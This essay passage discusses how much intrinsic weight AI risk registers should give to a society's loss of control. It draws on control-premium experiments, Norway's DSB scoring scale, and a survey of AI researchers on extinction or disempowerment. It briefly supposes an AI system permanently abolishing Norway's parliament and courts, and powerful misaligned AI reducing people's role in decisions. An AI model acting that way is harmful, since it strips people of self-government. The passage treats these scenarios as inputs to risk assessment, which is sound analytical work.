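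She might also set a high minimum because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns. To rule out these explanations, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, one with the payoffs from keeping the right and one with the payoffs from handing it to an agent who just met her minimum. Later, without mentioning the project, they asked for the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. Her minimum implied that she valued keeping the right and handing it over equally. If she asked for a larger payment in place of the second lottery, the difference was what the right itself was worth to her.

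On average, the 69 principals, mostly students, valued the lotteries from handing over control 16.7% more than those from keeping it. The difference was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. The average difference was positive in all ten games and about twice as large when the payoffs doubled. In an earlier experiment in Herz's doctoral thesis, with 36 principals and different payoffs, the difference was 14.2%. Measured in expected money, the difference in the main experiment was only 7.1%.

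In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice between betting on themselves and betting on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately asked participants how likely each person was to be right, to work out which bet had the higher expected payoff. To maximise their expected earnings, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

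Overconfidence can look like a taste for control in such experiments. In the 2012 working paper of *The Control Premium*, participants chose to control their payoff 20% more often than they would have if they had held accurate beliefs and maximised their earnings. A preference for control was the only explanation for just 34% of the difference.

People also hold on to control when the alternative is a machine. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on people's wish to bring about a result themselves, cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result. This suggests that they wanted some part in the decision more than full control of it.

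### From the laboratory to a society

The 16.7% does not work as a multiplier on each register entry's expected damage. Entry A, with 20 points of expected damage, would get an intrinsic component of 3.3. But entry C would get nothing, and the welfare system would get only 0.8 points even though it takes the most decisions out of people's hands. An intrinsic component that is always about a sixth of the consequence component would also be indistinguishable from a leakage of one sixth.

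The experiments also differ from a society's loss of control in ways that could make the right figure larger or smaller. In the experiments, a principal willingly gives up control to another person for one round of a game, whereas people who live under a system they can't stop may never have agreed to it and may never get control back. The argument from self-government is about the second situation.

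On the other hand, the principal decides alone, while a citizen shares control with millions of others. Sharing should make control over national AI policy worth very little to each citizen if people mainly like to determine results themselves, but it shouldn't matter much if they mainly object to being ruled without a say.

Some of the premium might even reflect a taste for power over others, which a register shouldn't count. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who thought slave owners in a democracy would never free their slaves because they loved to dominate. This is a fair worry, since the principal's decisions also affect the agent's earnings. But the premium was smaller when the two players' interests conflicted more, and one would expect the opposite if principals enjoyed imposing their will.

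Paying for control also doesn't show that losing it is a harm, since the principals may want it only out of habit. The experiments are reasonable evidence that most people want control for more than its immediate use, which is a reason not to set the intrinsic component to zero on the grounds that nobody would care. They provide almost no evidence about how large that component should be when a whole society loses control.

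### Norway's national risk assessment

Governments already score threats to self-government beside deaths and costs. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) assesses disasters that could strike the country. DSB's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* (2019) covers 25 scenarios, including a quick clay landslide in a city and a cyberattack on the financial system. DSB's *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019) explains how analysts score them on ten types of consequence:

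| What DSB wants to protect | Types of consequence |
|---|---|
| Life and health | People killed; people badly hurt or seriously ill |
| Nature and culture | Lasting harm to nature; cultural heritage ruined for good |
| The economy | Direct losses, such as repairs; indirect losses, such as missed business |
| A stable society | Public fear and anger; hardship in everyday life, such as power cuts |
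| Democracy and the capacity to govern | Harm to democratic values and institutions; lost control over territory |

The analysts give each type either nothing or a letter from A to E, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, and add up the points. To score the capacity to govern, they rate four features of the event from 0 to 3: the threat to parliament and government, the threat to institutions such as the courts and media, the violation of values such as free expression, and the violation of people's security and integrity. An average of 2.6 or more gives an E.

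DSB's scale gives self-government an implicit weight. An E is worth 16 points in every column, so the worst loss of capacity to govern counts the same as more than 300 deaths or more than 10 billion kroner of direct losses. Suppose an AI system permanently abolished Norway's parliament, courts and civil liberties without killing anyone or damaging anything. The governing column would add 16 points, and a total of 16 counts as "small". Public anger and anxiety could add another 16, which would make the consequences "moderate".

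This absurd result comes from using the scale for something DSB didn't design it for. DSB analyses events that could happen under present conditions, and the scale's governing column doesn't measure how long the loss lasts, so a parliament that can't meet for a month and one that never meets again could both get an E. Swing weighting would expose the problem, because raters would have to define the worst case before comparing it with 300 deaths.

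The points also don't rise in proportion to harm. Five deaths score 1 and 300 deaths score 8, so sixty times as many deaths get only eight times the score.

DSB has a good rule for separating intrinsic value from other benefits, but applies it to nature, not to control. When analysts score damage to nature, they must count its intrinsic value but not its recreational value for people. They must also exclude from indirect financial losses anything they score in another column. The governing column has no such instruction. Analysts score a terrorist attack for its deaths and again for violating people's security and integrity, which is legitimate only if the second score leaves out the deaths.

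Loss of territorial control is the closest of the ten types to loss of control in itself, and DSB did not use it in 2019. The assessment has a chapter on aggression by a foreign state but no scored scenario for it. DSB says the criterion needs revising before anyone uses it, and that the new version must treat foreign control of Norwegian territory as unacceptable even if the area is small and the period short. A one-day occupation of an uninhabited island that did no damage would then presumably still receive a score. That would count loss of sovereignty as a harm in itself, although DSB has not yet decided how much weight to give it.

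### Extinction or disempowerment

Surveys of AI researchers go much further than Norway, grouping loss of control with human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the group ran another round in 2024, with results listed as coming soon.

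Using the answer as the probability of a single catastrophe gives disempowerment the same severity as extinction. This assumes both that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is the last premise of Carlsmith's argument, and that it would be about as bad as extinction.

The joint question also doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Suppose one researcher expects a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, while another expects the reverse. Both would answer 5%. If disempowerment is a tenth as bad as extinction, the first researcher's expected harm is equivalent to a 4.1% chance of extinction and the second's to a 1.4% chance. Their combined probability is enough for a severity score only if the two outcomes are equally bad.

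Respondents may disagree about what to include. "Similarly" could mean that any permanent and severe disempowerment counts, or only disempowerment about as bad as extinction. A researcher who expects a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people live comfortably but powerlessly forever could reasonably answer either 10% or 1%.

Another version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control future AI systems. Its median was 10%, although any outcome it covers should also count as a result of AI advances. Different people answered the two versions, and similar shares gave at least 10% (51% and 47%), so part of the difference in medians may be chance. Mentioning loss of control may still have made the danger seem more likely.

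People often leave out disempowerment when they report the survey results. Grace and colleagues present the answers under a heading about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the question's framing, but for a register, the lack of separate figures for extinction and disempowerment is a more serious problem than any exaggeration. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same wording for an audience at Harvard. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, from a self-selected group, and it doesn't show how much of that was extinction either.

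The 2023 survey also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Deepfakes and other false information drew "extreme concern" from the largest share of respondents. AI systems with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. This suggests that researchers may not see loss of control and extinction as equally worrying when they can rate them separately. It doesn't show that they would give control a low weight, because a reduced role is milder than permanent disempowerment, and "concern" mixes likelihood with severity.

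Researchers could easily split the question by giving separate probabilities for extinction and for permanent disempowerment in which most people survive. They could then rate how bad that disempowerment would be if extinction counted as 100.

### How far the weight can move

None of this evidence gives a precise figure for the weight, so an assessor should test how much the ranking depends on it. In the simplest sensitivity analysis described by the Government Analysis Function, analysts move one uncertain input at a time to its highest and lowest plausible values, then try combinations. For a register, it is more useful to find the exact values at which the order changes, like the thresholds for *w* between entries A and B.

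Suppose the welfare system's loss of control is three times as bad as A's or C's, as in the earlier figures of 30, 10 and 10, but nobody is sure how many points loss of control should get. The damage scores are still 20 for A, 40 for B, 0 for C and 5 for the welfare system.

| Points for the welfare system's loss of control | Weight on control (0 to 100 scales) | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|
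| Below 22.5 | Below 0.36 | B, A, welfare system, C |
| 22.5 to 35 | 0.36 to 0.47 | B, welfare system, A, C |
| 35 to 60 | 0.47 to 0.60 | Welfare system, B, A, C |
| 60 to 120 | 0.60 to 0.75 | Welfare system, A, B, C |
| Above 120 | Above 0.75 | Welfare system, A, C, B |

At the assessor's figure of 30, B comes first, but not by much. B would also come first at 10, so an organisation with money for one repair only needs to know whether the right figure is above 35. If B's damage turned out to be 30 points instead of 40, that threshold would fall to 25, and the welfare system would come first at the assessor's figure.

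A range like this is more informative than a single weight, because readers who disagree with the assessor can see whether their disagreement matters. But if the control scores already include any of the harm from consequences, the thresholds will be wrong too.

### Who should choose the number

There is a good case for leaving the weight to a public decision. Engineers know more than most people about how likely an agent is to reach a hospital's network, but they have no special knowledge of how much a society should value its say over its own affairs. The Government Analysis Function similarly distinguishes subject experts, who advise on how options perform, from the people whose preferences set the weights. A company that builds AI systems also has an interest in giving little weight to other people's control over those systems.

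National risk assessments have already attracted this objection. *A better foundation for national security?* judges those of five Nordic countries, including Norway's, on their reliability and on how well they represent the public politically. It considers them a convincing corrective to how politicians and civil society see risks, but not reliable enough. In Norway, DSB typically gathers 20 to 40 specialists for a seminar on a scenario's consequences and takes responsibility for the final scores. That seems sensible for estimating deaths in a landslide, but not for deciding how many deaths are as bad as losing parliament.

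A company that has to choose a repair this week can't wait for a parliamentary debate to set the weight. If it leaves the intrinsic column of its register blank, anyone who adds up the scores will treat the blank as zero. Public decisions also have faults. Voters may react to the word "control" without looking at the range, and if most of them don't depend on the welfare system, they may undervalue the self-government of people who do.

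The urgency justifies only a provisional number. The assessor can enter 30 points for the welfare system, record who chose the figure and why, and print the thresholds beside it. Most choices between repairs will be the same whichever plausible number the assessor uses, and the company can make those at once. If people's estimates fall on both sides of 35, the choice between B and the welfare system depends on how much self-government is worth. An elected body or a panel of the people affected should decide that after seeing the engineers' damage estimates.
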